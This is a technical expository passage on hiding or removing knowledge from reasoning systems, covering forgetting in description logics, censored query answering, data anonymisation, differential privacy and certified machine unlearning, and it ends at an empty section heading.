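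In description logics, the result of forgetting is called a *uniform interpolant*. Lutz and Wolter (2011) define it in *Foundations for Uniform Interpolation and Forgetting in Expressive Description Logics* relative to Σ, the set of names to keep. A uniform interpolant of an ontology uses only names from Σ and entails exactly the same statements in those names as the original. In one of their examples, every university has an undergraduate student and a graduate student, and the classes of universities, undergraduates and graduates do not overlap. After "graduate" is forgotten, the ontology still implies that every university has a student that is neither an undergraduate nor a university. If "undergraduate" is forgotten too, all that remains is that every university has a student that is not a university.

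Some ontologies have no uniform interpolant. One of Lutz and Wolter's examples, recast in family terms, consists of the statements "every king is noble" and "every noble has a noble parent". The editor wants to forget "noble" and keep "king" and "parent". As with Ada's noble ancestors, the ontology implies that every king has an ancestor in each earlier generation. None of these consequences mentions nobility, so the interpolant would have to entail them all.

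To prove that no finite ontology can do this, Lutz and Wolter compare two families. In the first, a king has an endless line of ancestors, none of them kings. The second is the same except that the line stops after m generations. The statements in any finite ontology can cover only a limited number of generations. If m is that limit, the ontology's statements about the king are true in both families or in neither. The original ontology places no requirements on the other ancestors, because they are not kings. So a candidate interpolant that allows the first family, as it must, also allows the second. But the original ontology implies that the king has an ancestor m + 1 generations back, which the second family lacks.

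A loop like "every noble has a noble parent" is the obvious reason an ontology may have no uniform interpolant in ALC, but Lutz and Wolter also give three statements without any loop that have none. They prove that deciding whether one exists is 2-EXPTIME-complete for ALC. The worst-case running time is therefore doubly exponential, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ for an ontology of size n, and no algorithm can avoid this growth. When an interpolant does exist, its size is at most triple exponential in that of the ontology, and some ontologies require one that large. This last result showed that an algorithm from the year before contained an error, because its output never exceeded double exponential size.

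The growth occurs because a forgotten name may have kept the ontology short. Jung and Knorr describe an ontology in EL that uses about n auxiliary names as the digits of a binary counter. The counter lets the ontology state in a few lines that every complete binary tree of depth about 2ⁿ is of kind B, whichever of two labels each leaf has. Once those names are forgotten, the ontology must list the labelled trees separately. A tree with eight levels below its root has 256 leaves, so there are 2²⁵⁶ ways to label them, a number with 78 digits.

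Beth's theorem also fails in some description logics. According to Jung and Knorr, whenever the remaining vocabulary of an ALC ontology fixes a concept, ALC can define it, although the shortest definition may be doubly exponential in length. If concepts may refer to individuals by name, however, some concepts are fixed by the other terms but have no definition in the logic. This offers little protection, because description logics are fragments of first-order logic, where Beth's theorem guarantees a definition, so a reader can still define the concept there.

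### What forgetting tools achieve

Programs can often forget names from large, realistic ontologies despite these worst cases. The best-known tools for ALC are LETHE and FAME. LETHE uses a version of the rule-joining method that also handles statements about a thing's parts or relatives. Suppose every zorb has a part that is blue and springy, and anything hums if it has a part that is springy and heavy. After LETHE removes "springy", two statements remain: every zorb has a blue part, and a zorb hums if all its blue parts are heavy. The second, which would be hard to find by hand, holds because at least one of the blue parts is springy, so if all of them are heavy, that part is both springy and heavy.

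When the result would be an endless list, LETHE can use a *fixpoint*, a notation for a pattern that repeats forever, such as "has a parent who has a parent who ...". *ABox Abduction via Forgetting in ALC (Long Version)* (Del-Pinto and Schmidt, 2018) reports that with this notation the method always finishes and its output is at most double exponential in size. It also reports that only 7.2% of the interpolants in earlier experiments contained such patterns. LETHE may still return a fixpoint when an interpolant without one exists, and Jung and Knorr know of no practical method for deciding whether such an interpolant exists for realistic ontologies.

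FAME tries to rewrite the ontology so that a single statement, "every A is a C", contains everything needed to replace the name A with C. FAME cannot do this for every ontology, but when it can, the result preserves even consequences that only a logic much stronger than ALC can express.

Standard ontology software does not support fixpoints, so both tools can use auxiliary names instead. These are a poor substitute when the goal is to hide a concept. In the royal example, the fixpoint result is that every king has an endless line of ancestors. With an auxiliary name D, this becomes "every king is a D" and "every D has a parent who is a D", which is the original ontology with "noble" renamed to D.

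Editors can also use forgetting to find out what a reader would need to know to recover a target. Del-Pinto and Schmidt use LETHE to explain an observation that does not follow from an ontology. Their method finds the weakest assumption, in a chosen vocabulary, that would make the observation follow when added to the ontology. It adds the negation of the observation to the ontology, forgets the names outside that vocabulary, discards what was already known and negates the rest.

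The same steps work on the edited store that contained only q and the two rules. Adding "not h" and then forgetting h leaves q, "not p" and "not r". The editor drops q, which the store already contains, and negates the rest to get "p or r". Anyone who knows that p or r is true can derive h from this store, and no weaker assumption in that vocabulary is enough.

### Rules with exceptions

Forgetting faces a further obstacle in *answer set programming*, a rule language in which "not p" means that nothing justifies p, so new information can cancel old conclusions. A program's rules justify certain sets of statements, called its answer sets, and there may be several or none. Researchers want forgetting to satisfy *strong persistence*, which requires the shortened program and the original to have the same answer sets, ignoring the forgotten symbols, whatever rules someone later adds without using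 those symbols. *A Syntactic Operator for Forgetting that Satisfies Strong Persistence* (2019) describes this as preserving all direct and indirect dependencies among the remaining symbols. Gonçalves, Knorr and Leite showed in *On the Limits of Forgetting in Answer Set Programming* (2016) that this is not always possible. For example, suppose an editor wants to forget p and q in a program with the rules "p if not q", "q if not p", "a if p" and "b if q". The original justifies a and b together if someone adds a as a fact and requires b, adds b as a fact and requires a, or adds the rules "a if b" and "b if a". It does not justify both if someone merely requires both, because p and q exclude each other. A program that mentions only a and b can't reproduce all four results. An answer set must have no smaller set that also passes the program's test, and the first three results rule out {a}, {b}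 and the empty set as smaller alternatives to {a, b}, so {a, b} would also be an answer set in the fourth case. Gonçalves, Knorr and colleagues study three ways to relax the requirement for such programs in *When You Must Forget* (2017), and Jung and Knorr note that forgetting is always possible if later additions are limited to facts. If users may add rules, an editor must sometimes either keep the symbol or accept changes to conclusions that never mention it.

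## Keeping a secret from someone who reasons and has other sources

Contraction and forgetting both change the store. An operator can instead leave the store intact and control which answers users get from it. Logicians call this *controlled query evaluation*. A *policy* lists the secrets, and a program called the *censor* determines the response to each question. As Baader, Koopmann and colleagues (2021) note, a censor may refuse to answer or even lie.

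### The policy and the censor

In *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies (Extended Version)*, Cuenca Grau, Kharlamov and colleagues (2015) assume that users know the rules but cannot see the data, and that only administrators know the policy. A censor preserves confidentiality if the secret does not follow from the rules together with all the answers the censor would give. This covers every possible question, so a user cannot deduce the secret by asking more questions. A censor is optimal if no other confidentiality-preserving censor gives all the same answers and more.

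Suppose the store contains p and q, the public rule is "p and q give h", and the policy protects h. The censor cannot confirm both p and q, so the largest safe sets of facts are {p} and {q}. These are the same two sets that contraction left as remainders, and again logic does not determine which to choose. An operator with no preference could release only the facts in both sets, but the sets share none, so the user would learn neither p nor q.

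Cuenca Grau and colleagues study two kinds of censor. A view censor answers from an edited copy of the data, while an obstruction censor leaves the data unchanged and blocks every answer that fits a forbidden pattern. In one example, a social network has to hide who John's friends are, and his only listed friend is Bob. The view censor's copy replaces Bob's name with a meaningless label throughout, and the obstruction censor blocks every answer that mentions Bob. Both give the same answers here, but neither method can reproduce the other's answers in every case.

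Sometimes there is no best edited copy, because a larger one can always answer more questions safely. Suppose the store's only fact is that Ada admires herself, and the secret is that three people admire each other in a circle. The three need not be different people, so Ada alone completes such a circle. A user asks whether there is a line of n people, each of whom admires everyone further along. The true answer is yes for every n, because Ada can take every place in the line. Confirming this is harmless, since a line need not close into a circle. But an edited copy with only m people cannot safely confirm a line of m + 1, because someone would have to appear in it twice and so admire themselves, which would reveal a circle. Longer lines therefore always require a larger copy, whereas a censor that filters answers can confirm lines of every length. For the rule language Datalog, Cuenca Grau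 and colleagues prove that no program can decide in general whether a best copy exists.

### Refusals that reveal the secret

Suppose a censor answers truthfully but refuses when the true answer, combined with its earlier ones, would reveal h. It has already confirmed p, and the user now asks about q, which together with p implies h. If the store lacked q, the censor would answer "no", which does not reveal h. It therefore refuses only if the store contains q, so a user who knows how the censor works can infer q from the refusal and derive h.

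The censor can avoid the leak by deciding whether to refuse before it looks at the store. If either possible answer would reveal h, it refuses whether or not q is in the store, so the refusal carries no information about q. Users therefore also get no answer when q is absent and a "no" would have been harmless.

A lying censor would answer "no" in both cases, which works equally well for this one question. But its lies have to remain consistent. Suppose a and b are two secrets, both true. The user asks whether at least one of them is true, and the censor says yes, since that answer reveals neither a nor b. The user then asks about a and b separately. The censor has to say no each time to protect the secrets, and its three answers contradict each other. To avoid this, the censor has to treat "a or b" as a secret from the beginning.

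### Stores that a user cannot tell apart

A stricter definition of secrecy rules out leaks through the pattern of answers. In *CQE in Description Logics Through Instance Indistinguishability (extended version)*, Cima, Lembo and colleagues (2020) require that every store A have a counterpart A′ that does not imply the secret and for which the censor gives the same answers. The two stores are then *indistinguishable*, so even a user who knows exactly how the censor works cannot rule out that the real store is A′.

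This requirement is stronger than confidentiality. In an example from Cima and colleagues, a company wants to hide that a supplier works on both Project A and Project B. The store contains one supplier, c, who works on both. The censor withholds every answer that links c by name to Project A, but still confirms that someone works on A and that c works on B. These answers do not imply the secret, so the censor preserves confidentiality.

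A user can still work out the secret. In this framework the store's facts always name the individuals they are about, so if someone works on A, the store has a name for them. The censor gives no name, and it withholds names only for suppliers who work on both projects. The only supplier known to work on B is c, so c must work on A too. If the store could also contain facts about unnamed individuals, the leak would disappear, because a store containing only "someone works on A" and "c works on B" would give the same answers without any censoring. So whether a user can tell two stores apart depends partly on what kinds of store the user considers possible.

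Two optimal censors meet the stricter requirement in this example. One answers as if c worked only on B, and the other as if c worked only on A. Cima and colleagues also define a more cautious censor, which gives as many of the answers shared by all the optimal censors as the requirement allows. Here it confirms only that c is a supplier. In general, it ignores every fact that belongs to any support for a secret. That is far more than a minimal deletion set would remove, but nobody has to choose between p and q.

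The cautious censor is also easier to compute. Cima and colleagues prove that exactly one cautious censor always exists. For ontologies in DL-Lite_R, a description logic designed for querying large databases, they turn each user's question into an ordinary database query that returns the censored answer. Finding all the answers that every optimal censor gives is harder. These censors may all confirm that someone fits a description, but not always because of the same person, and no known method checks this quickly for all data.

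These results from 2020 concern conjunctive questions, which ask whether some combination of facts holds, such as "Is there a supplier who works on Project A?" Cima, Lembo and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies*, also consider questions that join several of these with "or". They compare two ways of using the optimal censors together:

- *Skeptical entailment* gives an answer if it follows from what each optimal censor releases.
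- *Intersection* first collects the statements that all the optimal censors release, and then gives only the answers that follow from that collection.

For conjunctive questions in DL-Lite_R, the two methods always give the same answers, and the user cannot distinguish the store from one without the secret, however many questions they ask. If questions can also contain "or", only the intersection method guarantees this indistinguishability.

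Skeptical entailment can leak h when the store contains p and q, which together imply h. One optimal censor releases p and the other releases q, so "p or q" follows from each release. Skeptical entailment therefore confirms "p or q" but neither p nor q separately. If the store contained only one of the two facts, there would be nothing to hide and the system would confirm that fact, so the user can infer that the store contains both and derive h. Intersection does not confirm "p or q", so its answers match those from an empty store.

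Indistinguishability can fail to protect against a user who knows something about the store from another source. Suppose a colleague knows that the store contains q. The cautious censor confirms q if the store contains only q but withholds it if the store contains both p and q, so when it doesn't confirm q, the colleague can infer that p is there too. The optimal censor that releases p also fails, because p is the fact the colleague lacked. Only the optimal censor that releases q and hides p protects h from this colleague, and it would fail against someone who knew p. To protect h from both people, a censor would have to ignore questions about p and q whatever the store contained.

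### Compliance and safety

Publishing data is riskier than answering questions, because anyone can combine a published file with other files. Cuenca Grau and Kostylev (2019), in *Logical Foundations of Linked Data Anonymisation*, describe a case from 2002 in which Sweeney disclosed confidential medical records by linking a medical database with a public voter list. The publisher had removed names and Social Security numbers from the database, and the voter list included postcodes, gender and ages.

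A publisher might require a release to be *compliant* or *safe*. A release is compliant if it does not imply the secret. It is safe if it still does not imply the secret when combined with any other compliant information. This definition excludes information that already implies the secret, because otherwise even an empty release would be unsafe.

In the running example, {p} is compliant but not safe, because {q} is also compliant and the two together give h. The release {q} is unsafe for the same reason. The contraction that deleted h, q and r from K and left only p therefore produced a compliant store but not a safe one.

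When the release and the outside information both consist of plain facts and the rules stay fixed, a release is safe if and only if it contains no fact from any support for the secret. If it contains such a fact, the other members of that support are compliant on their own, and someone who knows them can use the released fact to derive the secret. Conversely, if the release and a compliant set of outside facts together give the secret, the combined set contains a support. Because the outside facts are compliant, they cannot contain the whole support, so at least one of its members comes from the release.

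A deletion set only has to break the supports (sets of facts that together imply the secret) that the store contains. The test for safety must also include supports whose other members are outside the store, so the editor has to remove a fact that has no partner in the store but could have one in a library. Removing such facts can also eliminate a great deal of harmless knowledge, and to find them all, the editor must know every possible support.

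Publishers can often avoid deleting whole facts by replacing names with blanks. Cuenca Grau and Kostylev use a store with three facts: Alice saw Mary, Bob saw Mary, and Mary works in oncology. The secret is which patients have seen an oncologist. They consider three releases:

- Blanking out "oncology" gives a compliant release, but a staff directory that lists Mary's department completes it.
- Blanking out the two patients' names also gives a compliant release, but a list of who saw Mary completes that one.
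- Blanking out Alice, Bob and Mary gives a safe release. It still shows that someone saw a doctor in oncology, which is useful and harmless.

The third release is safe because an outsider cannot attach a fact to a blank. The outsider could conclude that Alice saw an oncologist only if the other source contained the whole chain from Alice to the oncology department, and that source would then contain the secret by itself.

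This argument fails when outsiders know that one of their sources is complete. Suppose the store also records that John is married to Alice and Linda to Bob. The publisher blanks out the patients and the doctor as before, but keeps the statement that John is married to the first blank. Someone with a marriage register cannot be certain that the blank is Alice, because the register might omit another of John's marriages. If they know that the register lists every marriage, the blank can only be Alice. Cuenca Grau and Kostylev therefore extend both definitions to cover sources that an attacker knows to be complete. Checking safety is fast for a fixed policy without such sources, but intractable in general with them.

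*Privacy-Preserving Ontology Publishing for EL Instance Stores* (Baader, Kriegel and Nuradiansyah, 2019) adapts compliance and safety to stores that describe each individual with a concept of the description logic EL, and shows how to compute the most informative compliant or safe generalisation of such a description. Suppose the secret is that Ada is a violinist with a child who dances. The description "violinist" is compliant but unsafe, because another source might state that she has a child who dances. The description "has a child" is safe, because any source that could complete the secret would have to state that she has a child who dances, which already implies that she has a child.

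### Outside knowledge without a limit

Safety in this sense covers outside facts but not outside rules. If the publisher releases a sentence x and an outsider knows "if x then h", the outsider can derive h. The conditional is still compliant, because it does not imply h by itself. If outsiders may know any compliant sentence, the only releases that never lead to h are those that follow from "not h". These include "if h then q", the kind of conditional that the recovery postulate preserves, but no store of useful facts consists only of such sentences.

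Statisticians face the same problem when they try to publish facts about a population without disclosing facts about its members. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a strict standard, that published statistics should not let anyone determine a person's details more accurately than they could without those statistics.

The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork argued in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful release can meet this standard against arbitrary outside knowledge. In her example, a person's exact height is secret, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. They can infer little about her height from that remark alone, but with the database they can calculate it exactly. Removing her record would not help, because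 this works even if she is not in the database.

Dwork's general argument rests on four premises, given here in simplified form:

- The release is useful, so it teaches its readers something, w, that they could not have predicted.
- The secret, y, is short and hard to guess, and the release does not disclose it to someone with no outside knowledge.
- A person who knew y would still be unable to predict w.
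- Outside knowledge can be anything, including information computed from both w and y.

Given these premises, there is always some outside knowledge that is nearly worthless alone but discloses y when combined with the release. One can construct it by encrypting y with w as the key. Suppose y is the digit 5 and the last digit of w is 7. An outsider learns only the last digit of their sum, which is 2. If all ten last digits of w are equally likely whatever y is, the 2 alone gives the outsider no information about y. After the release, the outsider sees the 7 and works out that y is 5. Real statistics are not perfectly random, so Dwork's proof first extracts a shorter, nearly random key from w. A further technique handles releases that give only approximate answers, so adding noise does not defeat the argument as long as the release stays useful.

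The readers of a database include the people who must not learn its secret. Encryption avoids this problem because the intended reader and the eavesdropper are different people, so the intended reader can understand a coded message while the eavesdropper learns nothing from it.

The theorem proves only that damaging outside knowledge exists, not that anyone has it, so it doesn't predict real leaks. Outside knowledge as contrived as a coded digit is probably rare, but the remark about Terry Gross is ordinary, and so is knowing one ingredient of a recipe. The argument rules out any guarantee that the useful knowledge that remains can never help someone recover the target. Dwork's own proposal, differential privacy, is a weaker guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can influence a release.

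### Perfect secrecy with independent facts

Gerome Miklau and Dan Suciu had proposed a standard in 2004 that sounds as strict as Dalenius's and that some releases can meet. It applies to database views, and they called it *perfect secrecy*. They treat the content of the database as uncertain and require that seeing the view V leave the probability of every possible answer to the secret query S unchanged:

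P(S = s | V = v) = P(S = s) for every s and every possible v.

Perfect secrecy is stricter than compliance, which only prevents a reader from deriving the secret with certainty. Suppose p and q are independent and each is true with probability one half. The secret h, which is true exactly when both are, then has probability one quarter. Revealing that p is true raises this to one half, so the release is compliant but violates perfect secrecy. If q were true with probability 99%, the same release would make a reader almost sure of h and would still be compliant. Perfect secrecy also forbids revealing that p is false, because that would rule out h.

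Miklau and Suciu give a test for perfect secrecy. A possible row of the database is *critical* for a query if adding or removing it changes the answer in some database. The view reveals nothing about the secret, whatever the probabilities of the individual rows, exactly when no row is critical for both. In the running example, p is critical for h, because adding it to a store that contains q changes the answer about h. A view that shows p fails the test because p is critical for that view too, and a view that shows only an unrelated fact s passes.

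This is compatible with Dwork's result because Miklau and Suciu assume that the rows are independent. Readers may have any opinion about how likely each row is, but may not know of any connection between rows. Suppose Ada and her brother Ben live together, and the database lists their addresses in separate rows. A view of Ben's address passes the test for the secret of Ada's address because the two rows are different, but a neighbour who knows that they live together learns Ada's address from it. The remark about Terry Gross is another such connection, between her height and a published average. Miklau and Suciu extend their analysis to some connections, such as the rule that a column identifies each row uniquely, but the publisher has to know about these connections and state them in advance.

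### What the guarantees assume

All of these methods depend on the publisher knowing the rules that a user will apply. Cima and colleagues assume in their 2020 paper that a user knows at most the ontology and the system's answers, and draws only logical conclusions from them. They call this model relatively simple and say it may need enriching for realistic cases. As with deletion, a user who knows a further rule may still derive the secret.

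The policy also has to describe the right secret. Cima and colleagues (2024) show that a simple policy can easily hide too much. A hospital that wants to conceal who its patients are might forbid anyone to learn whether any patient has been admitted. The censor must then avoid confirming that the hospital has patients at all, which everyone knows. They solve this by writing policies about what the user knows. One policy allows a user to know that some patients were admitted, but not that any particular patient was. Another makes an exception for patients who the user knows have consented.

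A policy can also hide too little. If h and g are equally dangerous and the policy lists only h, a perfect censor will confirm g. This is a serious weakness for hazardous knowledge, where the danger may lie in a combination that nobody thought to list.

Each guarantee assumes a different limit on what the reader already knows. Compliance assumes the reader knows nothing beyond the public rules. Safety allows the reader to know any set of facts that doesn't already reveal the secret, and perfect secrecy allows any beliefs about separate rows. An operator can prove that a store meets one of these definitions, but must use evidence about the likely readers to judge whether the definition's limit is realistic.

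## Removing the influence of training data

Nobody can locate p in a trained network's weights, but a developer who has kept the training documents can search for the ones that state p. Much machine unlearning research therefore defines removal in terms of documents. The developer selects a set X from the training data D and tries to obtain the model that training on the remaining documents, D∖X, would have produced. This goal is precise enough for proofs, but the proofs only cover which documents influenced the model, so they don't show that it can no longer conclude p.

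### Exact unlearning

Training starts from random weights and takes the documents in random order, so two runs on the same data give different networks. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare probability distributions over models. Unlearning is *exact* if it produces the same distribution of models as training without X. Retraining from scratch on D∖X meets this definition automatically, but it takes too much computation to repeat for every request.

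An outsider can't confirm exact unlearning by looking at the weights, because training with or without a document can produce the same network, and training twice on the same documents can produce different ones. Bourtoule and colleagues offer the training procedure as evidence, assuming that the company running it is honest. A knowledge base is easier to audit, since an auditor can check with one query whether it still entails the hazardous statement h.

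Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), makes retraining cheaper by limiting how far any document's influence can spread:

1. The developer divides the documents at random into groups called shards, with each document in only one shard.
2. A separate model trains on each shard and exchanges nothing with the others.
3. Each shard is itself divided into slices. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and the developer saves the weights before adding each slice.
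4. When a user submits an input, all the models answer and the majority wins.
5. To delete a document, the developer finds its shard, goes back to the weights saved before its slice arrived, and retrains that one model from there without the document.

The other models were not trained on the document, so they can stay as they are. The result has the same distribution as SISA training without the document, which differs from ordinary training of one large model without it.

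With 20 shards of 50 slices each, a single deletion could in the best case require 510 times less computation than full retraining. The measured savings were much smaller because multiple requests usually affect multiple shards. Bourtoule and colleagues found that retraining was 4.63 times faster for 8 deletions from a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times faster for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, retraining after 39 deletions was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy (counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the top five) fell by 19.45 points. A model trained on a twentieth of the data learns less, and voting recovers only part of the loss. Starting from a network already trained on other data reduced the drop to about two points.

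The proof also assumes that people choose their deletion requests without looking at the model first. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) extends the guarantee to requests made after seeing the model, by drawing the shards independently of one another. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls exact unlearning computationally infeasible for large language models and SISA's overhead prohibitive.

### Certified unlearning

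A cheaper approach accepts a small difference from retraining and proves a limit on it. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, write A(D) for the model that the training algorithm A produces from D, and M for the procedure that removes a document x. The procedure performs ε-certified removal if, for every set S of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ S) / P(A(D∖x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε.

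S might be all the models that answer a certain question correctly. With ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal, as in exact unlearning. With ε = 0.1 they differ by at most about 11%, and with ε = 1 by a factor of at most 2.72. A looser version lets either probability exceed e^ε times the other by up to a small number δ, to cover rare cases in which the ratio exceeds its limit.

A model's weights can be close to the values that retraining would give and still reveal the removed data. Suppose a feature occurs in only one training example, and a model gives that feature a weight of zero unless it has seen the example. If a removal procedure shrinks the weight to 0.001, the weight is very close to zero, but anyone who reads it knows that the example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues use a case like this to explain why they bound probabilities instead of distances.

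The same ratio appears in *differential privacy*, which compares A(D) directly with A(D′), where D and D′ differ in one document. If training satisfies that bound, no removal step is necessary, because the model hardly depends on the document. But the bound must hold for every document, including those nobody will ever ask to delete, and meeting it usually lowers accuracy a lot. With ε = 0, the model could not learn from its data at all. By contrast, a program that stores its examples and answers by finding the nearest one isn't differentially private, but it can unlearn an example exactly by deleting it from its list.

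Guo and colleagues work mainly with *linear models*, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. Training searches for the weights with the lowest *loss*, a measure of the model's errors. In their setting the loss is convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Deleting a training example changes the loss slightly, and a *Newton step* estimates the new lowest point.

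A model with one weight w shows how this works. Suppose w should be as close as possible to the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the loss is (w − 2)² + (w − 4)² + (w − 9)². The lowest point is the average, 5. To remove the 9, the developer needs two quantities at w = 5. The slope of the deleted term is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8, and the curvature of the two remaining terms is 2 + 2 = 4. The Newton step adds −8/4 = −2 to the weight, which gives 3, the average of 2 and 4. For a model with many weights the formula is

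w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ,

where w* is the trained model, Δ is the slope that the deleted example contributed, and H, called the Hessian, is a table of the remaining loss's curvatures.

The step produces exactly the retrained model when the loss is a sum of squares, as it is here. For other losses, the curvature changes along the way, so the result is slightly off, and the direction of the error could reveal something about the deleted example. To mask this error, Guo and colleagues add a random linear term to the loss during the original training. The errors add up with each deletion, and once their total exceeds the limit of what the random term can mask, the developer has to retrain.

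In a test on photographs of scenes, a model that allowed more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 had an accuracy of 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary model. Each deletion took about half a second, while retraining took 124 seconds. In a test on handwritten digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s required the largest corrections, because models tend to memorise unusual examples. A document containing rare technical knowledge might be difficult to remove for the same reason.

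### Why neural networks are harder

A neural network's loss is not convex. It has many valleys, and training ends in one of them. Where the loss curves downward in some direction, a Newton step can increase it, and where the loss is flat in some direction, the step can't be computed because the Hessian H has no inverse. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a repair from 2024 that adds the same positive number to the curvature in every direction, so that the loss near the model looks like a bowl. But retraining without the document might have ended in a different valley, which a local correction can't find. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) proves its results for convex losses and states that they should carry over only if the lowest point stays in the same valley after the deletion and the loss in that valley curves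 upward in every direction. Size is also a problem, because the Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with a billion weights, that is 10¹⁸ entries.

The method in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) scales the weights down to a fixed maximum length, then fine-tunes the network on the remaining documents. One version limits the size of each update and adds random noise after it. The method does not use the Hessian and assumes nothing about the shape of the loss. Earlier certified methods for non-convex losses required a smooth loss, and most also required a known limit on how quickly its slope changes, which is hard to compute for modern networks.

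The proof compares two runs of this noisy fine-tuning, one starting from the original model and the other from a model that never saw X. The limit on length keeps the two starting points from being too far apart, and the limit on updates keeps the runs from separating quickly. With enough noise at every step, an observer can hardly tell which run produced the final weights. The certificate therefore compares the result with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy fine-tuning. Afterwards the developer can fine-tune normally on D∖X to recover accuracy, since this cannot bring back anything about X.

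The networks in the main experiments had about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. Koloskova and colleagues removed a random tenth of the training images with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The noise reduced the larger network's accuracy almost to zero, but it reached 50% on a ten-class image task after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining from scratch. They also certified removal for a three-layer network placed on top of ResNet-18, a larger image network that was pretrained on public images and kept fixed. On a 100-class task, it reached 60% accuracy after 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

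These guarantees hold for real neural networks, but the savings are modest and the method scales poorly. It adds separate noise to every weight, so the length of the whole noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. At the same noise level per weight, the vector would be about 220 times as long for a network with a billion weights as for one with 20,000. Koloskova and colleagues list this dependence on size as a limitation.

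Work from 2026 has not closed the gap. *SoK* lists several types of certified methods for non-convex losses, including noisy gradient descent and Newton updates restricted to the most important weights. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) allows the retrained model to be arbitrarily far from the original, but its working example is still regression with a linear model. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026), which covers training spread over many computers, proves its guarantee for convex losses and leaves non-convex losses to future work.

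The certificate for the ResNet-18 experiment covers the whole model only on the assumption that nothing needs to be removed from the fixed part, which was trained on public data. Guo and colleagues make the same assumption when they classify film reviews using features from a language model trained on public text. The assumption makes sense for privacy, where the sensitive records are private, but it suits hazardous knowledge poorly because a model is likely to have learned p and q from public text.

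### A perfect certificate that leaks

Suppose the developer overcomes all these difficulties and removes every document that states h, with ε = 0. The model may still produce h, for the following reasons:

1. The certificate compares the unlearned model with one trained on D∖X.
2. D∖X may contain one document that states p and another that states q, even if X contains every document that states h.
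3. A model that has learned p and q may combine them and produce h when a user asks.
4. The certificate requires the unlearned model to behave like the comparison model.

The unlearned model may therefore produce h while meeting its certificate perfectly.

Under the fourth premise, the certificate implies that the unlearned model leaks h too. Suppose the comparison model would give h with probability 90%, and δ is negligible. With ε = 0, the unlearned model must give h with essentially the same probability. With ε = 1, its chance of not giving h is at most 2.72 times 10%, or about 27%, so it still gives h at least about 73% of the time. A stricter certificate only ties it more closely to a model that leaks. The bound does limit leakage when the comparison model rarely gives h. If that model gives h only 1% of the time, then with ε = 1 the unlearned model does so at most about 2.7% of the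 time. But this protection depends on a model trained on D∖X rarely giving h, which the certificate doesn't show. Showing it would require training a model on D∖X and testing it, or finding some other evidence.

Internet text easily satisfies the second premise. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on research into attacks on AI systems, point out that a model can learn much of the plot of *Harry Potter* without being trained on the book, because encyclopedia pages and reviews describe it. Here h itself remains in other documents, so the model doesn't have to infer it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper about what "unlearning" should mean, accept that if the remaining data contain the information, both a retrained model and a correctly unlearned one should be able to answer questions about it.

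The third premise is about what networks can do, and it will be true of some models and some facts but not others. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) reports evidence that language models can infer facts that aren't stated in any training document. One case in which the comparison model can make the inference is enough for the argument, because the definitions of exact and certified unlearning don't exclude it.

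Matching a retrained model sometimes requires more than not revealing h. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, and later has to make the model unlearn them. A model that refuses to answer those problems doesn't reveal the solutions, but it may still be better at mathematics because it was trained on them. If a model trained without the solutions would lack that skill, the unlearned model has to lose it too, however useful it is. Meeting the data standard is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for preventing a model from revealing h.

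### Concepts spread over many documents

A developer could respond by adding to X every document that states p. This involves the same choice between deletion sets as before, but with documents instead of facts, and it also removes harmless knowledge. Filtering documents out before training involves the same choice. Adding the documents also makes X much larger, and methods with useful guarantees for one record then either take much more computation or guarantee nothing.

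SISA's savings disappear when the documents to be removed are spread across most of the shards. If 60 documents spread randomly across 20 shards must be removed, the chance that a particular shard contains none of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so on average only about one shard avoids retraining. This fits the estimate by Bourtoule and colleagues that sharding helps only while there are fewer than about three removal requests per shard. With 1,000 documents, practically every shard needs retraining. A developer who can predict which documents will have to be removed can group them in a few shards, but must do so before training.

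Differential privacy's guarantee weakens even faster, because it bounds the effect of a single document. Changing one document can multiply a probability by at most e^ε, so changing k documents one after another can multiply it by up to e^(kε). For ε = 0.1 and k = 1,000, that factor is e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. If a model trained without the 1,000 documents had one chance in a million of giving h, the bound would allow the model trained with them to give h every time. This doesn't prove that the model has learned h, but differential privacy gives no reason to think it hasn't.

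The allowance δ also grows, to k × e^(kε) × δ for a group of k documents, according to Koloskova and colleagues. With δ = 0.00001 and ε = 0.1, this exceeds 1 at 100 documents, where the exponent is 10. Keeping the exponent at 1 for 1,000 documents would require ε = 0.001 for each document, and in their formula the noise variance grows at least with the square of the number of documents. In their 100-class experiment, differentially private training never exceeded 20% accuracy within 50 passes, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50 for the group.

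Some certificates avoid this multiplication. The noisy fine-tuning method of Koloskova and colleagues covers X as a whole, with the same ε whether X is one document or a tenth of the data. A large X therefore does not rule out a meaningful certificate in principle. But the developer still has to find all the documents in X, and the comparison model still learns from everything left in the training data.

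### What it means to unlearn a concept

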